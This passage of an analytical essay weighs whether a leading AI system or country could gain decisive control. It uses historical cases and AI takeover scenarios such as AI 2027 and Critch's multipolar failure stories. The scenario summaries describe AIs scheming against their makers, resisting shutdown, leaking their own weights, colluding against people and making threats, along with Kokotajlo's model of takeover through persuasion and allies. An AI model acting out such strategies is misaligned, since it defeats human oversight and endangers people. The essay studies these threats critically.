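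The main criticism of Ding's theory is that it works only in hindsight. Daniel Drezner objects that Ding gives no way to recognise a general-purpose technology in advance. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen make a similar point about institutions, which Ding judges effective partly because adoption followed. Ding answers that the form of training has changed from one revolution to the next, but that it has always served to broaden engineering knowledge. This helps explain the past cases, but a government in 2026 could not use it to decide which kind of training to pay for.

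David Kang offers the simpler explanation that Japan had too few people to match the American economy. Ding replies that in the early 1990s Japan's output per person reached about 85% of the American level and its total output reached 71%. But Ding also says that Japan had about half as many people, so on a consistent measure its total output would have been only about 43% of the American level. The 71% figure presumably reflects the high value of the yen. Kang's objection therefore seems stronger than Ding allows, at least for total output, which is what matters in Davidson's growth model. The objection does not explain why Germany gained less from its lead in chemistry than the United States did from machine tools.

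If Ding is right, a country with slightly worse AI could become richer than the leader by using it in more businesses. Current gaps of a few months between models would then matter less than differences in adoption. But general-purpose technologies have typically taken decades to raise productivity, and a contest between AI systems might be over long before then. Wei and Solingen also suggest that AI may be a special case because it replaces workers. An AI that could do an engineer's job would remove the shortage of skills that Ding's explanation depends on, and the leader might then adopt its own technology as fast as it could build the hardware.

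### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945, when it tested its first bomb, until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested one. This monopoly is probably the closest historical parallel to a decisive strategic advantage, and the United States did not use it to stop its rival. During this period, the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin for almost a year.

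One reason is that the advantage was smaller than it looked. The United States had about nine atomic bombs in the middle of 1946, 13 a year later and 50 in the middle of 1948. A team of about 40 people needed two days to assemble each one. In May 1949, a military committee under General Hubert Harmon studied a planned attack on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would kill as many as 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from advancing into Western Europe. The Soviet Union had kept fighting in the Second World War despite losing about 27 million people.

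The United States therefore needed hundreds of bombs, not just the first one, as well as aircraft that could reach their targets and probably an army to occupy the Soviet Union afterwards. In the polarity model, the time an attack takes matters as much as the length of the lead. Four years was a long lead, but it may have been too short for an attack that could reliably have prevented a Soviet bomb. An AI that could disable its rivals' computers would not have to spend years producing plutonium, so it could complete an attack much faster.

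Some people proposed using the monopoly. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, for example, suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of nuclear weapons. In 1946, President Truman's government instead proposed the Baruch Plan, under which the United States would give up its bombs once an international authority controlled the technology, but the Soviet Union rejected it. A preventive war would have killed huge numbers of civilians in a country that had just been an ally, and most American soldiers had gone home.

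The government also misjudged how much time it had. In July 1949, a month before the Soviet test, the Central Intelligence Agency estimated that the Soviet Union would most likely have its first bomb in mid-1953. A leader that overestimates its lead may delay a decision until the lead is gone.

Spying shortened the American nuclear monopoly but did not end it by itself. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed on details of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied the American design. Common estimates are that spying saved the Soviet Union one or two years, so without it the monopoly might have lasted five or six years instead of about four. The Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build reactors. The most valuable information, that a bomb would work, became public when the United States destroyed Hiroshima in August 1945.

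Kokotajlo reasonably takes the four-year delay as evidence that a leader can keep its secrets long enough to stay ahead, but the delay came largely from industrial work. A follower that already had the chips needed to run a stolen AI model could use it at once.

The US nuclear monopoly gives some support to the leader-only view's emphasis on the leader's aims. The United States did not dominate its rival, and it is hard to tell how far this was because it couldn't and how far because it didn't want to. A more ruthless government with the same bombs might have attacked. Still, the Soviet Union only had to survive for four years before it had its own bomb, and from then on any decision about nuclear war had to take it into account.

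### The Spanish and Portuguese conquests

The strongest case that a small lead can be decisive comes from the early sixteenth century. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) argues that an AI could take over without first being stronger than the rest of the world combined. He describes three men who conquered large areas with very few soldiers of their own.

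Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people. Cortés took its emperor hostage, lost control of the capital, and returned in 1521 to capture it. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and seized its emperor at their first meeting, but Spain took another 40 years to gain full control. Between 1506 and 1513, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque took a chain of ports around the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand European soldiers.

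Kokotajlo doesn't think technology alone explains these results. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training could have taken over Mexico. He suggests that the invaders also had better strategy and diplomacy, because they had experience conquering unfamiliar societies and their opponents had never faced such invaders. An AI might similarly win through better planning and persuasion, without new physical weapons.

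One objection is that disease explains much of the conquerors' success. European diseases eventually killed a large part of the population of the Americas, and the Inca empire was suffering from a plague and a civil war when Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo replies that smallpox reached the Aztec capital only after Cortés had already seized the emperor and fled the city, that it also killed Cortés's allies, and that it played no part in Afonso's victories. This is a good argument that disease was not necessary for every conquest, but it is less convincing for Peru, where Pizarro might have faced a united empire without the plague.

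The role of local allies is even stronger evidence against the idea that a tiny force conquered the Aztecs. At the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish soldiers and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, so Spaniards made up roughly 1% of his army. Many of the local warriors came from Tlaxcala, a state that had long resisted Aztec rule. From their point of view, they were using the Spaniards to defeat an old enemy.

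Kokotajlo's *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* describes conquest as a process of persuading people to obey, in which each victory brings allies for the next battle. A force of 500 that doubled with each success would number 128,000 after eight. A small initial advantage could then be enough for conquest, as long as it kept working and the new allies stayed loyal.

This model supports the case for AI takeover but fits the leader-only view poorly. The Tlaxcalans had less advanced weapons than Spain or its European rivals, but Cortés could hardly have won without them. An analyst who left them out would have predicted his defeat. Spain later broke its treaties with its local allies and took control of the whole region, although the Tlaxcalans kept a favoured status. A weaker party can therefore decide who wins but have little influence over what the winner does afterward.

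The size of Spain's technological lead is also debatable. Kokotajlo calls it modest because the Spanish mostly fought with swords and some exchanged their metal armour for Aztec cloth. But people in Europe and Asia had been working iron for more than 2,000 years, and the Aztecs and Incas had no iron weapons, horses or guns. The lead was enormous if measured by the time they would have needed to develop such technology themselves. Portugal's lead in the Indian Ocean was much smaller, since some of Afonso's enemies had more cannons than he did. Portugal gained ports and control of some trade routes there, but no large land empire.

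Control also lasted longer where the lead was larger. Spain ruled Mexico for 300 years, though it took a long time to replace many of the local rulers. Portugal dominated the Indian Ocean for little more than a century before losing the important port of Hormuz to Persian and English forces in 1622 and Malacca to the Dutch in 1641.

### What an AI leader would not share with past leaders

No past technology improved itself. Steam engines pumped water out of the mines that supplied their coal, and machine tools made parts for better machine tools, but people designed each improvement. Those people could spread what they knew by emigrating, as Slater did, or by passing on secrets, as Fuchs did. In his exchange with Davidson, Kokotajlo argues that this would end once AI systems did the research, because no human would know the important secrets and a leader could prevent its AIs from leaking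 them. Davidson agrees that spying would decline but thinks followers learn more from products and publications. Forethought's example of OpenAI publishing its o1 results supports his view, as does the bombing of Hiroshima, from which other countries learned that an atomic bomb was possible.

AI could also speed up technological progress. If technology advanced ten times as fast, a lead equivalent to the nuclear monopoly would last about five months. Governments would not necessarily deliberate any faster, so a human leader might lose its advantage before deciding whether to use it. An AI leader might decide quickly enough to avoid this.

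Past leaders also relied on other people to fight and govern for them. Britain ruled India largely through Indian soldiers and officials, and Spain worked through local elites. Their control could end when enough of these people stopped cooperating. As Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue, AI could replace these people, so the end of every past empire is only weak evidence that an AI's control would end too.

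The choice of cases introduces another bias, because successful conquests are much better known than failed ones. Kokotajlo anticipates this objection, explaining that he chose Cortés and Pizarro first, predicted that other conquerors from the same place and time would have similar stories, and then found Afonso. He adds that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, so the Spanish hadn't failed against many other empires. About six to twelve expeditions in the Americas found little and starved, but none of them encountered an empire.

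He was still searching for successes, and similar campaigns failed. Afonso himself attacked Aden in 1513 and failed to take it. Chinese fleets defeated Portuguese ships off Guangdong in 1521 and 1522, and Portugal's invasion of Morocco in 1578 ended with its army destroyed and its king dead. The successes weren't independent either. The three commanders shared a culture, weapons and methods, and Pizarro probably learned from Cortés, so their victories are weaker evidence than three unrelated ones would be.

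The other cases have similar weaknesses. There has been only one nuclear monopoly, and Ding's theory rests on three industrial revolutions with largely the same countries in each. A better test would list large technological leads, chosen without regard to what followed, and count how many led to lasting control. The list would have to include leads that came to little, such as China's lead in ocean-going ships in the early fifteenth century. Chinese fleets reached East Africa, but the government then stopped sending them.

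## Scenarios, war games and forecasts

No past leading AI system could improve itself, so anyone who wants to study a self-improving one has to imagine it. Some researchers write scenarios, which are detailed stories about how events might unfold. Others run war games, in which people play companies or governments and react to one another's moves.

A scenario can show that a series of events is coherent, and writing one can draw attention to people a formal model leaves out. A scenario can't show that the events are likely, because the details that make a story more convincing also make it less probable. Readers can still learn from it by asking which characters could act differently without changing the ending.

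### AI 2027

The best-known recent scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain that automates its own research. *AI 2027* draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, which are war games played mainly through discussion, and on comments from more than 100 people. In the first half of the scenario, other companies start 3 to 9 months behind OpenBrain. China's main AI company, DeepCent, steals one of OpenBrain's models in February 2027 and narrows the gap.

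| Date in the scenario | DeepCent's position |
|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | About 6 months behind |
| October 2027 | 2 months behind |
| November 2027, "race" ending | 3 months behind |
| December 2027, "slowdown" ending | Level with OpenBrain |
| February 2028, "slowdown" ending | Its AI speeds up research 150-fold, compared with 200-fold for OpenBrain's |

A two-month lag represents more progress as research speeds up. In June 2027, OpenBrain makes algorithmic progress 10 times as fast as it would without AI, so two months at that pace equal 20 months of ordinary progress. A later system, Agent-4, can speed up research 70-fold, which makes two months equal to almost 12 years.

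*AI 2027* splits into two endings in October 2027. A weaker model, Agent-3, has helped find evidence that Agent-4 is secretly working against its makers, and a whistleblower leaks a memo about it. A committee of company and government representatives then votes on whether to keep using Agent-4. It votes 6–4 to continue in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other, so two changed votes would switch the ending. Public pressure is part of the reason for the slowdown.

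In the race ending, Agent-4 designs a successor that wins the trust of American officials. DeepCent's AI is less capable but works out what is happening, and the two AIs secretly agree to support each other against people. They persuade both governments to accept a jointly designed AI as part of a peace treaty. The new AI inherits the aims of both and kills almost everyone in 2030.

In the scenario, the Chinese AI gets a share of the future despite being months behind, because neither AI wants to fight. This ending contradicts the view that the leading AI alone determines what happens to the universe's resources. But the follower makes no difference to whether people survive, because its aims are no better for people than the leader's. The scenario doesn't describe the Chinese AI's goals in detail "because it didn't seem important".

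In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and builds a replacement whose reasoning people can read. The replacement speeds up research only 20-fold, and OpenBrain loses its lead. The US government then closes the AI projects of the five next-best American companies and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world total rises from 20% to 50%. OpenBrain can be careful only because it gets these competitors' hardware. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028, and a committee of 10 to 20 executives and officials oversees it. Rodriguez and Cox summarise the scenario's two possible results as human extinction or "an irreversible concentration of power".

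Other countries barely affect either ending. European leaders call for a pause, Russia hints at countermeasures, and governments in the Middle East, Africa and South America watch as they become less relevant.

A common objection to *AI 2027* is that real AI companies are much closer in capability than OpenBrain and its competitors are in the scenario. In October 2026, Epoch AI's index had three American companies nearly level. The scenario's reply is that the company with the best research AI improves faster than its competitors and pulls away. This is the first step of the takeover argument, and *AI 2027* assumes it without providing new evidence.

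### How the forecast has changed

The year in the title was the single year the authors thought most likely, but their median forecasts were somewhat later. They have since compared the scenario with events several times.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the estimate to about 75% in July after more data came in. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

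A much larger change came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this would put AI's effect on the pace of research five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They all now expect AI that can fully replace human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. METR was uncertain about its estimate, though, and would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times the historical rate.

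These revisions make the scenario's timing more credible, but they don't test its claim about which developers matter. METR's estimate covers only Anthropic, and Anthropic's competitors may have sped up just as much.

### A closer race

Rewriting the scenario is one way to test its reliance on a single front-runner. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each only a month behind. It also has Agent-4 resist shutdown.

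The followers change the story almost immediately. Elaris uses NeuroMorph's research on reading an AI's internal workings to build Elara-3, which turns out to be aligned. The two companies merge, and the US government has Elara-3 and Agent-4 test each other. Agent-4 makes the results unclear, but the president shuts it down anyway and later gives most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris.

Agent-4, which has already let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it, forms an alliance with DeepCent's AI. It then publishes its own weights and offers to help dozens of governments that fear American dominance. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, India and Brazil, start using it. The United States offers to share 15% of its AI computing power among other governments that agree to inspections, and many accept. Iran attacks an Elaris data centre with drones, and Russia and China threaten a nuclear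 response if American AI continues to advance.

Elara-3 and the United States have regained a narrow lead by this point and would probably win a war. But the two misaligned AIs can threaten enormous destruction, which Elara-3 wants to prevent. The three AIs agree to divide space, with 50% going to DeepCent's AI, 25% to Agent-4, and 25% to Elara-3 to manage for the United States and its allies. The leading system gets only a quarter of the resources because weaker systems can make threats that it isn't willing to match. Christiano worried about the same problem when he considered whether people could copy an unaligned AI's strategy.

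This ending is better for people than the race ending, but the closer race may not be the reason. The rewrite also makes alignment slightly easier and the US government somewhat more competent. Its author acknowledges that he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team, and that this is partly why Elaris succeeds. A cleaner comparison would change only the number of companies.

He was surprised that his ending was so similar to the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, in which AIs also make a deal. He had tried two other endings and run into problems with both, and he isn't sure whether the similarity reflects something real or a lack of imagination. Because the same small group helped choose the events in both stories, the similarity is weak evidence that AIs would make such a deal. The alternative to the agreement holding was a world war, which was harder to work out, and this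 was largely why he chose the branch in which it holds.

### Harm without a leader

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes several scenarios in which no AI system ever pulls ahead. In one, companies that use AI to automate management make decisions faster and outcompete the others, so human managers gradually lose their roles. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another, in ways too fast and complex for people to follow. For years they produce cheap goods, and most people are pleased. But they also use up things people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen. By the time everyone understands this, the companies are too well defended and too important to daily life for anyone to stop them.

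Replacing one system in this story would not change the ending. If a careful company withdrew, its competitors would take over its customers. Critch calls this kind of process "agent-agnostic", meaning that it would continue with different participants. The most capable AI could pass a safety test while the danger remained, because the danger comes from how the companies interact.

In the discussion under Critch's post, Christiano objected that the story still depends on AI that doesn't do what its owners want. Shareholders don't want to suffocate, and if each had a capable and honest AI adviser, the advisers would warn them long before the oxygen ran out and could help them negotiate limits. This objection is strong for the story's last stages, when the danger is obvious and shared by everyone, but weaker for the earlier ones, when each company gains from moving fast and the harm falls mostly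 on others. Critch also argues that competition affects which AI systems companies choose, so they might not wait for honest advisers.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar loss of control across the economy, culture and the state. Institutions serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultural movements need human followers. If AI can fill these roles, institutions lose much of their reason to look after people, even if no AI plans to take power.

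For example, a government that gets 60% of its revenue from taxes on people's work has good reason to keep them healthy, educated and employed. If taxes on AI companies increased its total revenue tenfold while revenue from taxes on work stayed the same, that share would fall to 6%. The government would then have more to lose from offending the AI companies than from neglecting its workers.

The harm can spread from one institution to another. Richer AI companies could pay for lobbying and favourable media, and sympathetic governments could then remove rules that require human involvement. Losing influence in some areas would make it harder for people to resist in others.

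One objection is that people would see this happening and vote to stop it. They would also start with most of the world's property and all of its votes, and could use AI to defend their interests. Norway was a well-established democracy before it found oil, and it remained one after oil gave its government a large income that didn't depend on citizens' work. Kulveit and colleagues reply that competition would put anyone who tried to keep people involved at a disadvantage. A company that kept human managers would lose business, and a country that protected human jobs might fall behind its rivals.

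This reply depends on there being rivals. A world government, or a leader with lasting control, could keep people involved without fearing that another country would overtake it. Gradual disempowerment is therefore a danger mainly when the leader-only view is false and power remains divided. It can also happen within one dominant country if its own companies compete freely.

Neither work shows how likely such an outcome is. They add to scenarios like *AI 2027* by describing how people could lose power in a way that no vote about a single system would have prevented.

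### Two powers and everyone else

Colin Kahl, a former senior official in the US Department of Defense, forecast in *Foreign Affairs* in 2026 that AI would lead to a world with two unequal powers, the United States and China. In such a world, the leading country would have to take the second into account, and most other countries would have little say.

In *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal reports that American organisations produced 40 notable AI models in 2024, Chinese ones 15 and European ones three. The American lead in computing power is even larger. Other powers, such as India, Japan and the Gulf states, hope to specialise in one part of the supply chain or to gain as much from using AI as the leaders do from inventing it.

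Ding's work on earlier technologies gives some reason to think this could succeed. Segal is more doubtful. He thinks the middle powers will never catch up if the best models keep needing enormous amounts of money and energy and AI starts to improve itself quickly. Countries that don't catch up could still influence the outcome by refusing to host data centres or to supply essential machines, as the Netherlands could with ASML's equipment. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog argued that governments outside the two leading countries, including poor ones, could use their remaining leverage to demand shared control of AI. The commenter also expected everyone far from the centres of power to become increasingly powerless.

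Counting countries also doesn't show who controls the technology within them. Segal notes that American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while federal spending on non-defence AI research was about $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year. When Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk while American forces were still using its model. A two-power forecast could be right about the balance between countries without settling whether a government or a company would make the most important decisions in each.

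### What happens when people play it out

War games let people make choices that a scenario's author might not have thought of. The one with the longest published record is Intelligence Rising, in which players usually run leading technology companies and the governments of the United States and China. They choose what research to fund and which policies to adopt, and can spy on or sabotage one another. Facilitators decide the results.

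*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes patterns that facilitators saw in 43 of these games over four years. Races made the situation less stable. Players often reached international agreements and then struggled to keep them. Cybersecurity was critical because rivals could steal or damage a leader's work. Unexpected crises sometimes changed the direction of a game. Good outcomes usually required cooperation between players who had strong reasons to compete.

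Followers did change results in these games, where they could take away a leader's advantage or help make an agreement work. The games provide much less evidence about everyone else, since a game without a player for India can't show whether India matters. The findings are also facilitators' impressions of games whose rules they or their colleagues designed, and rules that make theft easy will make cybersecurity seem important.

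The AI Futures Project's tabletop exercises show some of the same patterns. Kokotajlo wrote of the scenario with three American companies that a few months of geopolitical upheaval followed by a grand treaty seemed too fast and too optimistic to him. He took it seriously anyway because things like this happen "quite often" in the exercises. He didn't say how often. Players who know the game will soon end may also be more willing to sign a treaty than real governments would be.

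War games would be more useful if organisers ran the same one many times and changed only one feature, such as whether the second company is one month or nine months behind. They could then compare how often the leader gets its way. With 20 games of each kind, they could detect only a large difference, but the results would still be more informative than impressions from games that differed in many ways.

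### What a six-week delay can do

At the end of November 2026, the leading company, Anthropic, postponed training its next model until at least January, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). In the announcement, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), chief executive Dario Amodei says the delay of at least six weeks is meant to improve security and alignment. He calls it very substantial because leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart".

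Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

The estimate is so small mainly because Anthropic delayed a training run but continued its research. The group's model estimates how much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) AI needs before it can take over coding and then the rest of AI research. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains that since August the forecasters have preferred to base the requirement for coding on how much AI already speeds up software engineers. During the delay, Anthropic's existing models can still write code, and its researchers can still run experiments and improve the algorithms that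 the next model will use. Two to three days is 5% to 7% of six weeks, so the delay is roughly equivalent to doing research 5% to 7% more slowly for six weeks.

Anthropic is trying out a waiting period, during which it won't use a newly finished frontier model for research on more capable AI. Amodei has proposed that all the leading companies wait 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much such a wait would delay superintelligence.

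| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training one model six weeks later | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each model | Full automation of AI research | 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
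| 60-day wait for each model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies repeatedly. It still gains much less time than one might expect because research continues with the best model already in use, which, as Gould and Bostock point out, is only slightly worse than the new one. Lifland's figures also rest on the generous assumption that the wait applies to every small improvement.

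The figure of two to three days does not show that a leading company has almost no power over the pace of AI. Even a company with no competitors would lose little time if it postponed one training run and kept doing everything else. The estimate also leaves out other measures. A commenter on the announcement noted that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers to safety work as well.

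A leading AI company can speed up the frontier by itself, but it can slow the frontier only by about the length of its lead. If a company six weeks ahead stopped all its research, the second company would reach the same level six weeks later and then set the pace. The frontier would lose at most about six weeks, unless the second company slowed down too. If all American companies stopped together, the delay would be limited to about their lead over China, which Amodei says is rarely more than 6 to 12 months.

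This is a serious problem for the leader-only view if making AI safe takes longer than that. Lifland thinks it will take many years, so the United States should pause its AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. In July, the AI Futures Project set out such a plan, which relies on a deal between the two countries that each side can verify. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would delay superintelligence until 2040. Amodei seems to expect American companies could make the risks very small with less international help. If he is right, the leading country's choices matter most, but all of its major companies still have to cooperate.

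In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies said that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI research across companies and countries. Employees chose whether to sign, so the statement doesn't show what a typical employee thinks.

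### What experts expect

Few surveys have covered whether researchers expect one dominant AI system or many. The clearest example, which Clarke, Carlier and Schuett published in 2021, is now mainly of historical interest. They asked 75 researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential, and to estimate how likely various scenarios were to have been the cause. In one scenario, a single superintelligent AI took control. Others included war, deliberate misuse and many AIs gradually gaining influence. No scenario stood out as the most likely, and most respondents had little confidence in their answers.

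The survey shows that even people who worked on these risks saw the leader-only view as one possibility among several. But it came out before ChatGPT, and it covered only catastrophes, so a respondent might have considered a single dominant AI an unlikely cause of catastrophe because they expected such an AI to be safe.

There are few recent results on how power will be divided. Most surveys and forecasting questions from 2025 and 2026 are about when AI will reach some level of ability, or how likely a disaster is. The best available numbers on the division of power are individual guesses such as Kokotajlo's and Delaney's.

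Forecasters could answer more useful questions, such as how many months behind the second-best company will be when the leading company automates its AI research, or whether any company will own more than half of the world's AI computing power in 2030. The answers would show how large a lead forecasters expect, but not whether the leader could use that lead to gain control.

There is some reason to be cautious about such forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while the heads of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. A forecaster who underestimates how fast AI improves may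 also underestimate how much a lead of a few months is worth. But followers improved quickly too, so these errors don't show that forecasters have underestimated how far ahead the leader will be.
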